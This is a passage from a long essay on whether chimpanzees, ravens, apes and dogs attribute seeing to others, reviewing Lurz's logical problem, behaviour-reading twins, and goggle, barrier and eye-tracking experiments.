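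For sight, a good candidate is direct line of gaze, an unobstructed straight line from an individual's eyes to an object. The philosopher Robert Lurz proposed that chimpanzees track this line, which a barrier, a turned back and a closed door all interrupt. If the category also covers whether an individual has had a direct line of gaze to the food in its present place, it fits the uninformed, misinformed and replaced dominants. It even fits the helper who was away when the key moved in Whiten's experiment with Panzee, so a single category covers all these cases without listing alternatives joined by "or".

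Clear barriers are harder to account for, since only opaque things interrupt the line. Fitzpatrick doubts that we can make sense of "opaque" without an idea of visibility. But a chimpanzee could sort barriers by whether it can see the food through them itself, and it could do this without thinking about seeing.

Sound is harder to include, because line of gaze can't explain why chimpanzees in a study by Melis and colleagues stole food through a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. *Snipping or Editing?* suggests that a chimpanzee could group sight and sound under "detection", which needn't be a mental idea, since litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. The chimpanzee would remember getting food when it hid behind a rock and when it suppressed its food call, and would class both as going undetected.

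However, a rival may notice something some time before it reacts. If "detected" refers only to the reaction, it names the outcome that the chimpanzee is trying to predict. If it refers to something that happens in the rival earlier, the chimpanzee is inferring a state that it can't observe, and it starts to look like a mindreader. Fitzpatrick raises the same difficulty for any behavioural substitute for "seeing". The substitute must not turn out to be a mental concept itself. It has to be broad enough to fit everything the animals respond to, but not so broad that no animal could plausibly learn or inherit it.

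Still, the trapdoor experiments don't show that chimpanzees have one category for both sight and hearing. The animals could have one abstraction for gaze and another for noise. A shared variable would add a link rather than save one, because the tunnel and trapdoor experiments measured only one kind of action, taking food.

### Leaving mental states out and denying them

*Snipping or Editing?* describes Povinelli and Vonk's appeal to parsimony as a "razor of silence". If behavioural abstractions are enough to explain the results, a scientist has no need to mention ideas about mental states. Leaving those ideas out of the explanation doesn't mean denying that chimpanzees have them. A chimpanzee with only the abstraction and one that also infers a mental state from it would both leave the food that Joe had watched someone hide, so the result gives no reason to attribute that inference to chimpanzees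 or to deny that they make it.

Povinelli says that he and Vonk never argued that ideas about mental states play no causal role in animals, only that experiments of this type can't provide unique evidence for them. Judith Burkart and Adolf Heschl went further. They repeated the 2000 food competition with marmosets, a kind of small monkey, and got similar results. In 2007 they concluded that the more parsimonious explanation was that marmosets respond to gaze "without understanding visual perspective". Fitzpatrick points out that the results were also consistent with the marmosets understanding it. Saving one link doesn't show that marmosets lack the idea without a separate reason to think that the explanation with fewer links is more likely to be true.

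In 2008, Povinelli, Penn and Keith Holyoak also argued that only humans have the kind of higher-order reasoning that ideas about mental states require. Showing that behavioural abstractions are sufficient can't support that conclusion. Failures can support it, at least to some extent, when a mindreader should have succeeded, so the begging experiments are relevant to it in a way that Joe and Mary are not.

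### Rules that come after the results

In a 2013 chapter that Halina quotes, Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers object that a behaviour-reading account is "only capable of 'predicting' new findings after they are discovered", by adding a new rule each time. The conditions of an experiment always differ in some observable way, so once the results are in, a critic can always credit the animal with a rule about that difference. If subordinates had preferred the food behind the clear barrier, a critic could have suggested that they had learned that rivals avoid barriers. An explanation gains little support from fitting the actual result if it would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Halina adds that the critics haven't said which behaviour-reading skills a given species should have, apart from those that would explain its results on mindreading tests.

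This criticism is fair against the bare claim that some abstraction will be enough, but not against a specific abstraction proposed in advance. Povinelli and Eddy had worked out how chimpanzees would beg if they treated postures, faces and eyes only as signs of what a person would do, and Povinelli reports that the results matched this model in one condition after another. The hypothesis that chimpanzees track only direct line of gaze also makes risky predictions. If it were true, they shouldn't have cared which trapdoor was noisy.

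Supporters of mindreading have also added explanations afterwards, such as the suggestion that chimpanzees failed the begging experiments because the tasks weren't competitive. Povinelli says the research group that promoted this suggestion undermined it with a 2017 experiment.

Fitzpatrick proposes testing whether chimpanzees are as good at learning regularities as the behaviour-reading account assumes. The existing evidence is mixed. In one condition, Melis and colleagues rewarded chimpanzees for responding to an arbitrary cue that affected what the competitor would do, and the chimpanzees failed to learn it. But in the begging experiments, Povinelli's chimpanzees typically learned the harder distinctions between people who could and couldn't see them within 4 to 20 trials. It is plausible that evolution has prepared chimpanzees to learn about faces and eyes but not about arbitrary signals.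 To answer Fletcher and Carruthers, though, a critic would have to say before the next experiment which cues chimpanzees can learn easily.

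## Lurz's logical problem: a behaviour-reading twin for every mindreading hypothesis

Chimpanzees can't observe mental states directly, so anyone who claims that they mindread must have some idea of which observable facts they infer those states from. Robert Lurz uses these facts to construct a rival explanation before an experiment takes place. He supposes that the chimpanzee predicts behaviour directly from the same facts, without inferring a mental state. This gives a complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis, or twin for short. The logical problem, which Susan Hurley and Matthew Nudds discussed under that name in 2006, is the objection that every mindreading hypothesis has a twin that predicts the same results, so the results can't favour one over the other.

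### The recipe

Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* (2014), quotes the recipe from Lurz's book *Mindreading Animals* (2011). It has three steps:

1. State the mindreading hypothesis. An animal expects another individual to do something because that individual is in a certain mental state, which tends to lead to that behaviour.
2. Identify the observable facts from which the animal would infer the mental state.
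3. Put those facts in place of the mental state, so that the animal predicts the behaviour from them alone.

In a commentary on Halina's *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), Lurz discusses the opaque-barrier test from 2000, in which subordinate chimpanzees preferred food that a barrier hid from the dominant. On the mindreading hypothesis, the subordinate has learned that dominants tend to go for food they see, so it expects the dominant to leave the hidden piece. But it can tell whether the dominant sees the food only from the positions of the dominant's eyes, the barrier and the food. On the behaviour-reading twin, the subordinate has learned that dominants tend to go for food in their direct line of gaze, so it expects the dominant to leave the hidden piece because the barrier interrupts that line. Both hypotheses predict that the subordinate will take the hidden food.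 They also make the same prediction when the barrier is clear, since a clear barrier blocks neither the dominant's view nor its line of gaze.

A direct line of gaze to something is a matter of geometry, and a person can have one without seeing the thing. For example, someone might not see a glass door or a white dot on a white background, even when it is directly in front of them.

In *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, Roche explains how Lurz thinks a chimpanzee could recognise an opaque barrier without thinking about seeing. If it sees the barrier but not an object it remembers being there, it classes the barrier as opaque.

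Lurz also cites studies in which chimpanzees followed another individual's gaze to distant objects and used gaze to find hidden food. He therefore has evidence beyond the food competition experiments for the ability he credits them with.

### One cue instead of many

Whiten's argument requires several cues for the intervening variable to connect to actions. But if a chimpanzee simply perceives whether a line of gaze runs from its rival to the food, there is only one cue, and three links connect it to the three actions in the earlier example. Adding the variable "hasn't seen it" makes four links, one from the line of gaze to the variable and three from the variable to the actions.

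With a single cue, including the variable always adds one link, however many actions there are. The variable also no longer restricts what the animal can do. With *m* cues and *n* actions, the measured effects must satisfy (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) equations, and this number is zero when *m* is 1.

Lurz rejects the argument from unification for this reason. In a passage Buckner quotes, he says the argument doesn't work well for mental states with "fairly circumscribed observable grounds", and he thinks seeing is one of these.

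Buckner replies that whether line of gaze is one cue or many depends on how we describe the animal. A chimpanzee may experience it as a single relation, but its brain must still compute it from the direction of a head and the positions of a barrier and the food. Even if the chimpanzee combines these cues unconsciously, something has to explain why it combines them. An intervening variable is therefore still needed, although this argument doesn't show that the variable is mental.

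Buckner also proposes an experiment in which a chimpanzee could hardly perceive the line directly. The food lies on a surface that slopes up to a peak in the middle. The subordinate sees the barriers but not the food from one position, and the food but not the barriers from another. It never sees the dominant's eyes. It would have to combine the two views to choose the safe piece. Success would show that the animal can connect separate cues, though it might still be connecting them to work out a line.

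### Which alternatives an experiment has to exclude

Lurz doesn't ask experimenters to exclude every conceivable behaviour-reading explanation. Roche gives the example of a child who correctly predicts that her dog will run after a bone across the yard. On the mindreading hypothesis, she notices that the dog's eyes are open and that nothing blocks its line of gaze to the bone, infers that it sees the bone, and expects it to run. On the behaviour-reading twin, she predicts the running from the same two observations without inferring that the dog sees the bone.

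If she had instead learned that the dog runs across the yard whenever she comes home from school, she would also be reading behaviour, but her rule would not be the twin, because it uses different evidence from the mindreader's. An experimenter could rule it out by testing her at another time of day. This kind of control can't rule out the twin, because the twin uses the same evidence as the mindreader, and removing that evidence would affect both.

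Kristin Andrews, reviewing Lurz's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2012, explains that on Lurz's view researchers need to exclude only complementary hypotheses. Lurz thinks no experiment could control for every plausible behaviour-reading hypothesis. Roche agrees that nobody could exclude every possible one, but sees no reason why researchers couldn't exclude all the plausible ones.

How much behaviour reading a real animal could do is a separate question. In *Tracking and Representing Others' Mental States*, Butterfill imagines a "behaviour reading demon" with unlimited intelligence and a perfect knowledge of history. It has no concept of minds, yet it predicts behaviour at least as well as any mindreader. He thinks even the strictest experimenter needn't rule out that a chimpanzee is such a demon.

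Butterfill doubts that real behaviour-reading could explain the misinformed condition of 2001, in which the food was moved after the dominant's door had closed. To learn the relevant behaviour pattern, a chimpanzee would have to connect events separated by gaps of any length. Butterfill cites evidence that chimpanzees can learn patterns with one such connection, but he thinks it would be a major discovery if they could learn this one.

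A defender of the behaviour-reading twin could answer, as Povinelli and Vonk do, that the chimpanzee only has to remember which rival was facing the food when the food reached its current place, rather than the whole sequence.

### Yellow bananas that look orange

According to Roche, Lurz thinks the logical problem has no solution for simple seeing, so he proposes testing whether chimpanzees understand how things appear to others. An animal can have a direct line of gaze to an object and still mistake it for something else. Lurz's example is an insect that looks like a leaf. A subordinate chimpanzee that knows it is an insect might predict that a dominant will leave it alone, even though the dominant is looking straight at it. Lurz suggests that mindreading evolved for situations in which appearances mislead.

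Lurz's fake-banana experiment has two training phases and a test. In the first phase, a subordinate and a dominant compete for real yellow bananas and fake orange ones, which differ only in colour when seen from a distance. The subordinate should learn that the dominant takes yellow bananas that it can see and reach, and leaves orange ones. In the second phase, the subordinate alone learns that a clear barrier doesn't change how objects behind it look, while a see-through red barrier makes yellow objects look orange. The experimenters teach this with toys, not bananas, so that the subordinate can't learn in advance how a banana looks behind a red barrier.

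In the test, a yellow banana lies on the subordinate's side of a red barrier, and an orange banana lies on the subordinate's side of a clear barrier. If the subordinate understands that the yellow banana looks orange to the dominant, it should expect the dominant to leave that banana, and should take it. If the subordinate relies only on line of gaze, it should expect the dominant to go for the yellow banana, because the red barrier doesn't block the line. The mindreading hypothesis and this behaviour-reading twin therefore make different predictions.

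One weakness is that a subordinate would also take the yellow banana if it ignored its rival, since the other banana is fake. The version in Andrews's review avoids this by putting a yellow banana behind each barrier, so the subordinate should prefer the one behind the red barrier only if it expects the dominant to go for the other.

Andrews doubts that even this version solves the problem. A subordinate might treat the red barrier as a strange thing that blocks or alters the line of gaze, and so expect the dominant to go for the banana behind the clear one. An experimenter could probably rule this out by using a food that dominants want when it is orange. If a yellow object looked like that food through the red barrier, a mindreader would leave it for the dominant, but a subordinate that thought red barriers blocked gaze would take it.

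### Buckner's twin

Buckner argues that Lurz didn't apply his own method fully. Line of gaze is only part of the evidence that the yellow banana looks orange to the dominant. The rest is the colour of the barrier and the colour, shape and size of the object behind it. The full behaviour-reading twin has to include all of this evidence.

In Buckner's version, the subordinate groups yellow objects in the open with yellow objects behind a clear barrier, and orange objects in the open with yellow objects behind a red barrier. It learns that animals unfamiliar with the barriers behave the same way towards everything in a group. It has watched the dominant pass up orange bananas in the open, so it expects the dominant to pass up a yellow banana behind a red barrier too.

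| Hypothesis | What the subordinate learns about red barriers | Does it take the yellow banana behind one? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindreading | They make yellow things look orange | Yes, because the banana looks fake to the dominant |
| Line of gaze alone | They leave the line of gaze open | No, because the dominant will go for it |
| Buckner's twin | Yellow things behind them get the same treatment as orange things in the open | Yes, because the dominant leaves orange bananas |

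Buckner compares this to the experience of a Japanese colleague learning to drive in Germany. In Japan, a flashing red light at night means stop, and a flashing yellow light means the driver has right of way. When the colleague saw a German driver slow down at a flashing yellow light on an empty road, he realised the light worked like a flashing red one at home. He could then predict what German drivers would do in situations he had never seen.

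The twin also makes the right prediction in the test with an orange food that dominants want. Its rule is that dominants will treat a yellow object behind a red barrier as they treat an orange object of the same shape, not that everything behind the barrier is safe. If dominants take the orange object, the subordinate should leave the yellow one.

A subordinate that has never seen another chimpanzee react to a red barrier would need some other way to form the second group. Buckner suggests that it might notice its own behaviour, since at first it would have treated yellow toys behind the barrier as orange ones. Experimenters could prevent this by letting it watch objects pass behind the barrier without ever handling them. But the objects would still seem to offer it certain opportunities for action, just as a pencil standing in a glass of water looks bent and seems graspable where it isn't.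 Anything that shows the subordinate how a barrier changes appearances also shows it how the barrier changes these apparent opportunities. Buckner concludes that no further control can separate the appearances from the opportunities.

The two situations in the second group have nothing observable in common except that they look alike to the subordinate. The behaviour-reading twin therefore works only if the subordinate uses its own reactions to predict its rival's, which some researchers would already call mindreading.

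### A twin that looks inward

Roche raises a similar difficulty for a design that Lurz and Carla Krachun proposed in 2011. A chimpanzee watches an experimenter put a large grape and a small grape into two transparent containers. A human competitor then comes in, looks at the containers, and sometimes chooses first. During training, the competitor always reaches for the larger grape. In the test, the containers make the large grape look small and the small grape look large.

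A mindreading chimpanzee should choose the shrinking container for itself, because it knows the large grape is inside. When the competitor is about to choose, it should look towards the magnifying container, because it expects the illusion to fool the competitor. Lurz and Krachun argue that a behaviour-reader would favour the shrinking container in both cases, because it has learned that competitors take the larger grape and it relies on its own knowledge of which grape is larger.

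Roche's twin hypothesis is that the chimpanzee has instead learned that competitors take the grape that looks larger *to the chimpanzee itself*. Such a chimpanzee attributes no mental state to the competitor, but the hypothesis predicts the same mixed pattern. Letting the competitor watch the grapes go in could separate the two hypotheses. A mindreader might then expect the competitor to reach for the shrinking container, while Roche's behaviour-reader would still look towards the magnifying one. But to pass this version, a chimpanzee would have to understand that the competitor doesn't believe what it sees, so a chimpanzee that understood appearances but not beliefs would fail.

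### Halina's reply

Halina thinks that no single experiment could exclude the twin, and that this isn't a special problem for animal research. She traces it to the theoretician's dilemma, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1958 while discussing Skinner. If a theory's unobservable terms serve their purpose, they connect some observations to others. A law could then connect those observations directly, so the theory could do without the terms. (It can also do without terms that don't serve their purpose.) For example, if thirst connects dry food to drinking, a psychologist could say that dry food leads to drinking and leave out thirst.

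In Halina's version, the animal takes the place of the theoretician. A mindreader can't observe mental states directly, so it must know that certain observable situations lead to seeing, and that seeing leads to certain behaviour. It can then connect the situations to the behaviour, and a critic can always say that this connection was all it used. Hempel held that being able to do without unobservable terms is no reason for scientists to give them up. Halina says the same about attributing mindreading to chimpanzees.

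She thinks a collection of experiments can provide the evidence that a single one can't, and explains why using two of John Stuart Mill's methods. In the method of difference, an experimenter changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. This can't isolate seeing, because nobody can change what a dominant sees without also changing a barrier, a door or the direction of its head. In the method of agreement, the experimenter keeps one thing the same and varies everything else. If many situations produce the same response and have only one thing in common, the animal is probably responding to that. A chimpanzee that treats closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier alike would probably be responding to the fact that the other individual can't see.

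Halina accepts that a single observable cue common to all the experiments would undermine this argument, but she says there isn't one. Direct line of gaze is the obvious candidate:

| What the experimenters varied | What line of gaze has to mean |
|---|---|
| Opaque or clear barrier | The rival has a line to the food now |
| Head or body turned away | The same |
| Eyes closed | The same, if eyelids count as barriers |
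| Food moved while the door was shut | The rival has had a line to the food in its present place |
| One dominant replaced by another | This particular rival has had such a line |
| Opaque or clear tunnel, with the human staring ahead | The human could have a line to the chimpanzee's arm |

No single arrangement of eyes and objects is common to all of these, so Halina is right about the simplest version of the cue. Lurz can still cover the list by letting the chimpanzee track lines of gaze that a rival has, has had or could have. Lines that a rival could have are the hardest to define. A person with her back turned could also have a line to the food if she turned round, so the chimpanzee would need some sense of which lines are easily available. Noise doesn't help Halina, because her argument is only about what others see.

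In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina develops the earlier complaint that behaviour-reading would have fitted the opposite results too. Suppose a runner weighs the same before and after a marathon, on scales that register only changes of a kilogram or more. This is good evidence that she didn't lose five kilograms, but not that she didn't lose half a kilogram. Similarly, Halina argues, the chimpanzee experiments could have produced evidence against mindreading, but not against behaviour-reading.

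Lurz answers that this isn't true of the line-of-gaze hypothesis, and his argument is the stronger one. If subordinates had shown no preference in the 2000 experiment, or had preferred the visible food, that would have counted against line of gaze as much as against seeing. And if chimpanzees track only line of gaze, the experiment would still have come out as it did.

### How much an animal must do to count as a mindreader

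The dispute also depends on what counts as mindreading. Penn and Povinelli's 2007 definition requires only an inner state that varies reliably with another individual's cognitive state, and they accept that grouping different-looking behaviours by their common mental cause is enough to qualify.

This standard is weak and admits much of what sceptics want to exclude. In a food competition, a dominant nearly always sees what is in its direct line of gaze, so an inner state that tracks line of gaze also varies with seeing. Buckner points out that the sceptics' own argument implies this. If line of gaze is one of the few cues to seeing, anything that detects it will be a reliable guide to seeing. His two groups of banana situations would probably qualify as well, since the situations in each group look different but have the same effect on what an animal sees. He also finds the definition vague,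 because it leaves open how reliable the connection must be and in how many circumstances it must hold.

Lurz adds the requirement that an animal that attributes perceptual states must be able to tell appearance from reality and recognise that others can be subject to illusions. Yet he criticises Povinelli for requiring animals to regroup dissimilar behaviours, because people may not need this skill for many ordinary attributions. Buckner replies that people seldom need to attribute illusions either, especially ones they aren't experiencing themselves at the time.

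Butterfill's distinction between tracking a mental state and representing it helps explain the disagreement. An animal tracks what another sees if some state of the animal depends, not just by accident, on what the other sees. It could do this, within limits, by representing only the other's line of sight. In his lecture notes, *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, Butterfill accepts Halina's view that the problem is a sceptical one but asks why an animal couldn't track mental states in many different circumstances without representing them. Mill's methods can show that chimpanzees track seeing. Whether tracking it is enough for representing it is part of a more general problem about what any inner state represents.

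Under the weak standard, it makes sense to keep adding cues to seeing, and Buckner suggests testing whether chimpanzees can learn that the gaze of a "blind" rival is harmless. Under Lurz's standard, another such cue adds little, and researchers need situations in which a rival looks straight at something and is mistaken about it.

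## Experiments where the animal knows a cue only from its own experience

A chimpanzee that has spent years watching others around barriers could have learned how they behave near each kind. In 1998, Heyes proposed an experiment that would remove this opportunity. Chimpanzees would first learn to wear two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. For half of the animals, the red pair would be opaque and the blue pair see-through, and for the other half the reverse. The chimpanzees would never see anyone else wear either pair, and from a distance they could tell the two pairs apart only by the colour of the rims.

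The chimpanzees would also learn which trainer to follow. One trainer would stay in the room and another would leave while a third person hid food in one of four containers. Both trainers would then point to a container, and the one who had stayed would point to the container with the food. On occasional test trials, both trainers would stay but wear goggles during the hiding, one a see-through pair and the other an opaque pair. A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the trainer in the see-through goggles. On these trials Heyes would reward either every choice or none, so that the chimpanzees couldn't learn which trainer to follow during the test itself.

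Povinelli and Vonk adapted the idea in *Chimpanzee minds*, using a red bucket that leaves the wearer in darkness and a blue one that the wearer can see through. After trying on both, the chimpanzee can beg from either of two people wearing them. In any such test, they wrote, the cue must be arbitrary, as the colour of a bucket is, and the animal must never have seen how others behave when the cue is present. If a chimpanzee begged selectively from the person in the blue bucket, researchers could be "highly confident", in their view, that it represented her as seeing.

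### Why an intervening variable predicts success

In the earlier example with three cues and three actions, adding the red bucket as a fourth cue requires three more rules if each cue is linked to each action separately, but only one more link if the cues are connected to the actions through the intervening variable "hasn't seen it".

The number of new links matters less than how the chimpanzee could acquire them. It could learn the rule "don't beg from someone in a red bucket" by watching people in red buckets, or by begging from them and getting nothing. The experiment prevents both, and such a rule is very unlikely to have evolved. A chimpanzee with only a list of learned cues should therefore choose at random. But if wearing the bucket teaches it that red goes with not seeing, the variable is already linked to the right actions.

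This prediction assumes that the chimpanzee uses the same variable for itself and for others. It might have learned from watching others that a turned back and a closed door have the same effects and grouped them under one variable, but not connected that variable to the darkness inside a bucket. It would then fail the test even though it has an intervening variable, so failing is weaker evidence against such a variable than passing is for one.

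### Chimpanzees with masks and boxes

The first attempt with chimpanzees, which used buckets with opaque or see-through visors, gave a negative result. Human infants did better in a 2008 study by Meltzoff and Brooks, who gave some 18-month-olds an ordinary blindfold and others a trick one that looked opaque but could be seen through by the wearer. The infants who had worn the trick blindfold were more likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze.

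In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test with 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. For eight minutes, an experimenter held a mask between the chimpanzee's eyes and toys and pieces of fruit. One mask was opaque, and the other was a fly screen that the chimpanzee could see through. Later, the experimenter held a mask to her own face and turned towards a target on one side. The chimpanzees looked at the target on about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced.

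Following someone's gaze takes a chimpanzee almost no effort, so it may do this without considering whether the other can see. In a second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from an experimenter who would pull it away if she saw a hand reaching for it. The food lay in two boxes, one with an opaque lid and one with a fly-screen lid. While the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see a peanut through the screen but not through the opaque lid. Once they were closed, both looked opaque from where the chimpanzee sat, although the experimenter could still see through the screen. She looked down at a point midway between the boxes, so neither her posture nor her eyes showed which lid she could see through.

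The chimpanzees reached into the opaque box on about 56% of trials, significantly more than half (P=0.036). Each had 24 trials, so on average they made one or two more correct choices than they would have by guessing. No individual did significantly better than chance. The group did just as well when the second lid was obviously transparent. Karg and colleagues note that a 2006 experiment with opaque and clear tunnels had found a preference of almost the same size.

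The experiment has two weaknesses besides its small effect. First, the chimpanzees lost the food whenever they chose the screen, so they could have learned to avoid it during the test. Karg and colleagues found no improvement between the first and second sessions, but with so small an effect, any improvement would be hard to detect. Second, the preference for the opaque box disappeared in a control where the experimenter left the room, but this control paired the opaque lid with the transparent one. Nobody checked whether chimpanzees that were alone would treat the opaque lid and the screen alike.

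### Ravens and peepholes

Ravens hide food for later, and other ravens steal it. When a rival is watching, a raven finishes hiding its food sooner and returns less often to improve the hiding place. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, used these habits in an experiment with two adjoining rooms. Covers could close the windows between the rooms, and each cover had a small peephole.

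The experimenters first recorded how each raven hid food when it could see another raven next door through open windows, and when the windows were closed and it could only hear the other raven. Then each bird learned to watch through a peephole as a person buried cheese in the next room, and to go in and find it. In the test, the windows were closed, one peephole was open, and a hidden loudspeaker played raven sounds in the empty room. Nine ravens took this test, and a tenth did not because it was afraid of the peepholes.

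With the peephole open, the ravens finished hiding their food sooner than when all the openings were closed (P=0.012) and made fewer trips to improve their hiding places (P=0.024). They went back to look at the food just as often, which counts against the idea that strange noises had made them generally cautious. Neither their hiding time nor the number of improvement trips differed significantly from when the windows were open, but with nine birds this is only weak evidence that they treated the two situations alike.

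Someone looking through a peephole can see only part of the next room. The ravens hid an average of 2.78 items outside the visible part and 1.78 inside it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P=0.297). They acted as if someone might be watching, but there is no good evidence that they worked out what a watcher could see.

Bugnyar and colleagues say that Whiten's criterion is the closest thing to a standard that both sides accept, and that the ravens meet it. An open window with a raven behind it looks very different from a peephole with noises behind it, but both changed the same two behaviours. With two cues and two behaviours, an intervening variable requires as many links as connecting each cue directly to each behaviour, but it adds one constraint. If the peephole has nearly as much effect as the window on how fast a raven finishes, it should also have nearly as much effect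 on return trips. The results fit this, and unlike those of the chimpanzee food competitions, they come from two behaviours in the same animals. But both behaviours are part of guarding food, so a single state of wariness about thieves could produce them.

It is also unclear whether the birds relied on their own experience of looking through the hole. Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020), in *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*, point out that only birds that had passed the peephole training took the test. Untrained ravens might have behaved in the same way. During the training, a person on the far side of the peephole also called the raven's name and showed it cheese through the hole. Although the ravens had never encountered another raven at a peephole, they had encountered somebody there, which Povinelli and Vonk's second condition was supposed to prevent.

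### Apes watching a film

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) compared 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans) that had different experiences with a barrier. Each ape spent about five minutes with a white cloth barrier while an experimenter moved objects behind it. The cloth was see-through at close range for 24 apes and opaque for the other 23. From further away, the two cloths looked the same.

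All the apes then watched the same film. A man sees someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. While he is there, the costumed character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker records where the watching ape looks. An ape should expect him to try the first box if it thinks he saw nothing from behind the barrier, but has no reason to expect him to try either box if it thinks he saw everything.

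Seventeen apes didn't look at either box while the man was reaching. Among the other thirty, those that had experienced the barrier as opaque spent a larger share of their looking time on the first box than those that had experienced it as see-through (P=0.033). Only the first group favoured that box more than chance would predict. Both groups saw the same film, so the man's behaviour can't explain the difference. Kano and colleagues also checked that the two groups had paid equal attention when the object moved.

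The evidence is still thin. The apes' first looks showed no clear effect. In the opaque group, 7 of 13 looked first at the predicted box, compared with 6 of 17 in the other group (P=0.46). Kano and colleagues note that total looking time has given more consistent results than first looks in similar studies. But only one of their two measures showed a clear effect, and doubling its P value to correct for testing both would raise it to 0.066. Some apes also started with a black barrier, which frightened one chimpanzee and was hard to see through, so the researchers switched to a white one and analyzed only those trials.

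If the effect is real, it shows more than the food competitions did, because the apes expected the man to act on something that was no longer true. In 2008, Call and Tomasello had found no evidence that chimpanzees form such expectations.

### Dogs that learned the barriers but didn't apply them to people

When an experiment gives a negative result, it often isn't clear whether the animals learned the cue. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) checked this before their main test. They used a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel, one with a transparent screen inside and the other with an opaque one. After each dog had seen both screens, an experimenter hid behind the tunnels and made chopping noises with a knife and board. Of the 32 dogs that went on to the main test, 23 went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen, even though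 they couldn't see the screens from where they started.

In the test, the experimenter looked through one of the tunnels at a bucket on the dog's side. The dogs tended to look where she was looking, but whether her tunnel was transparent made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 60 other dogs could steal food that a person had forbidden them to eat. They took longer to steal it when she was behind a curtain between the tunnels than when she had left the room, but they didn't start with the food that the opaque screen hid from her.

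The dogs had little reason to choose carefully in the second experiment, since the experimenter never stopped them from eating both pieces. Lonardo and colleagues accept that this might explain the result. Still, the dogs used their knowledge of which tunnel they could see through when they wanted to watch somebody, but not to predict what somebody else would do. In earlier studies, dogs had responded to whether a person's eyes were open, whether she was facing them, and whether the room was dark. An animal with a list of learned cues would be expected to succeed with familiar cues like these and fail with a cue it knew only from its own experience. But chimpanzees tested with the face masks also failed until food was at stake, when they did slightly better than chance.

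### Being unable to see and being unable to act

Kristin Andrews objected in 2005 that a chimpanzee could pass the goggles test without any idea of seeing, and *Snipping or Editing?* restates her argument. A chimpanzee that puts on opaque blue goggles learns that it can't find food or avoid walls while wearing them. It may conclude only that wearers of blue goggles "can't do things". That would be reason enough to steal from them and not to beg from them.

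Derek Penn and Povinelli, though more sceptical about chimpanzee minds than the test's critic, defended the test in a 2007 reply. They said the chimpanzee has to realise three things: that the opaque visor leaves its wearer generally unable to tell what is going on, that another wearer would be in the same condition, and that somebody in that condition won't respond to begging. Knowing that the condition makes a wearer bump into things wouldn't tell the chimpanzee what will happen when it begs.

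Their reply doesn't settle the matter for buckets and goggles. A chimpanzee that fumbled for food in the dark could infer that a person in the same bucket will fumble too, and so won't hand over any food. "Can't do things" would then be an intervening variable, with its own links to begging and stealing. Andrews's objection is weaker against the experiment with the boxes. Neither lid hindered the experimenter's hands, so she could pull the food away equally well with either one. The chimpanzees had also learned about the lids by looking at peanuts, which didn't stop them from doing anything else.

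Andrews thinks the variable's content matters less than its role. She says that what Penn and Povinelli call an epistemic condition could just as well be an informational one. If evidence of an intervening variable is enough to show mindreading, she thinks the chimpanzees and ravens have provided it.

### Remembering what a barrier blocks

Povinelli has since rejected these results for a different reason. Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, reconstruct what an ape in Kano and colleagues' experiment would have to think. In their reconstruction, the ape learns that the cloth doesn't block the straight line between itself and the objects behind it. Later it watches the man go behind the same cloth. It concludes that nothing blocks the line between him and the boxes, and uses that to predict what he will do, without using the concept of seeing. They compare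 this to an empty frame turned edge-on to the ape. An ape that had earlier watched objects pass behind the frame would know that it doesn't block anything, even though the opening is no longer visible.

Kuznar and colleagues explain the raven results in the same way. The raven hears a rival next door and remembers that a clear line runs through the peephole. It guards its food because the rival could be standing at the end of that line. Kano and colleagues accept that the apes in their own experiment might also have used lines of sight.

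The comparison with the empty frame leaves out the fact that, in the film, the cloth hid most of the man from the ape. An ape that judged the cloth by what it could see at that moment would conclude that it blocked the line. To treat the line as open, the ape would have to rely on what it had seen through the cloth close up. Whether someone can see through mesh depends on how close they are, whereas a line between two points is open or blocked at any distance. Henley and Povinelli answer that the ape can simply remember that the cloth doesn't block anything, without thinking about how it looks from far away. That is possible, but the ape would then be using its own past view to predict how someone else will behave, as in Buckner's version of the experiment with coloured barriers.

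If their argument is right, it also counts against the bucket test that Povinelli himself proposed with Vonk in 2003. A chimpanzee could remember equally well that the red bucket blocks lines of gaze and the blue one doesn't, so passing the test wouldn't be evidence of mindreading either.

### A rival that misjudges a stick

Lines of sight can't explain success when a rival sees an object but is wrong about it. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016), in *Differing views*, tested this with two edible sticks of the same length, fixed to one side of an upright board. One stick reached further over the top. The chimpanzee on that side could see that the sticks were equally long, but its competitor on the other side saw only the ends and would think one was longer. The competitor chose first, in private. The chimpanzee then had to guess which stick was left, so it should have avoided the one that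 looked longer to the competitor.

In the first study, sixteen chimpanzees chose that stick less often when they had a competitor than when they were alone (P=0.007). But they had preferred it when alone, perhaps because it was higher up, and they chose at random when they had a competitor. They could have expected the competitor to want the same stick they did. To test this, Karg and colleagues cut a notch in the board so that both sticks could hang at the same height, and repeated the experiment with eleven other chimpanzees. These chimpanzees had no preference when alone, and the competitor made no difference to their choices. Six-year-old children did better, choosing the shorter-looking stick on 75% of trials if they played against a competitor first.

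Karg and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees in the first study had projected their own preference onto the competitor. The failure in the second study is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chimpanzees had trouble even in training, when one stick really was longer and both players could see this. After the competitor had taken the longer stick, the chimpanzees in the first study still chose its empty place on 60% of trials. In the second study they did so on 45%, which was not significantly different from chance. If chimpanzees can't reliably avoid a stick that their rival obviously wants, the task is unlikely to show whether they understand a rival's mistake.

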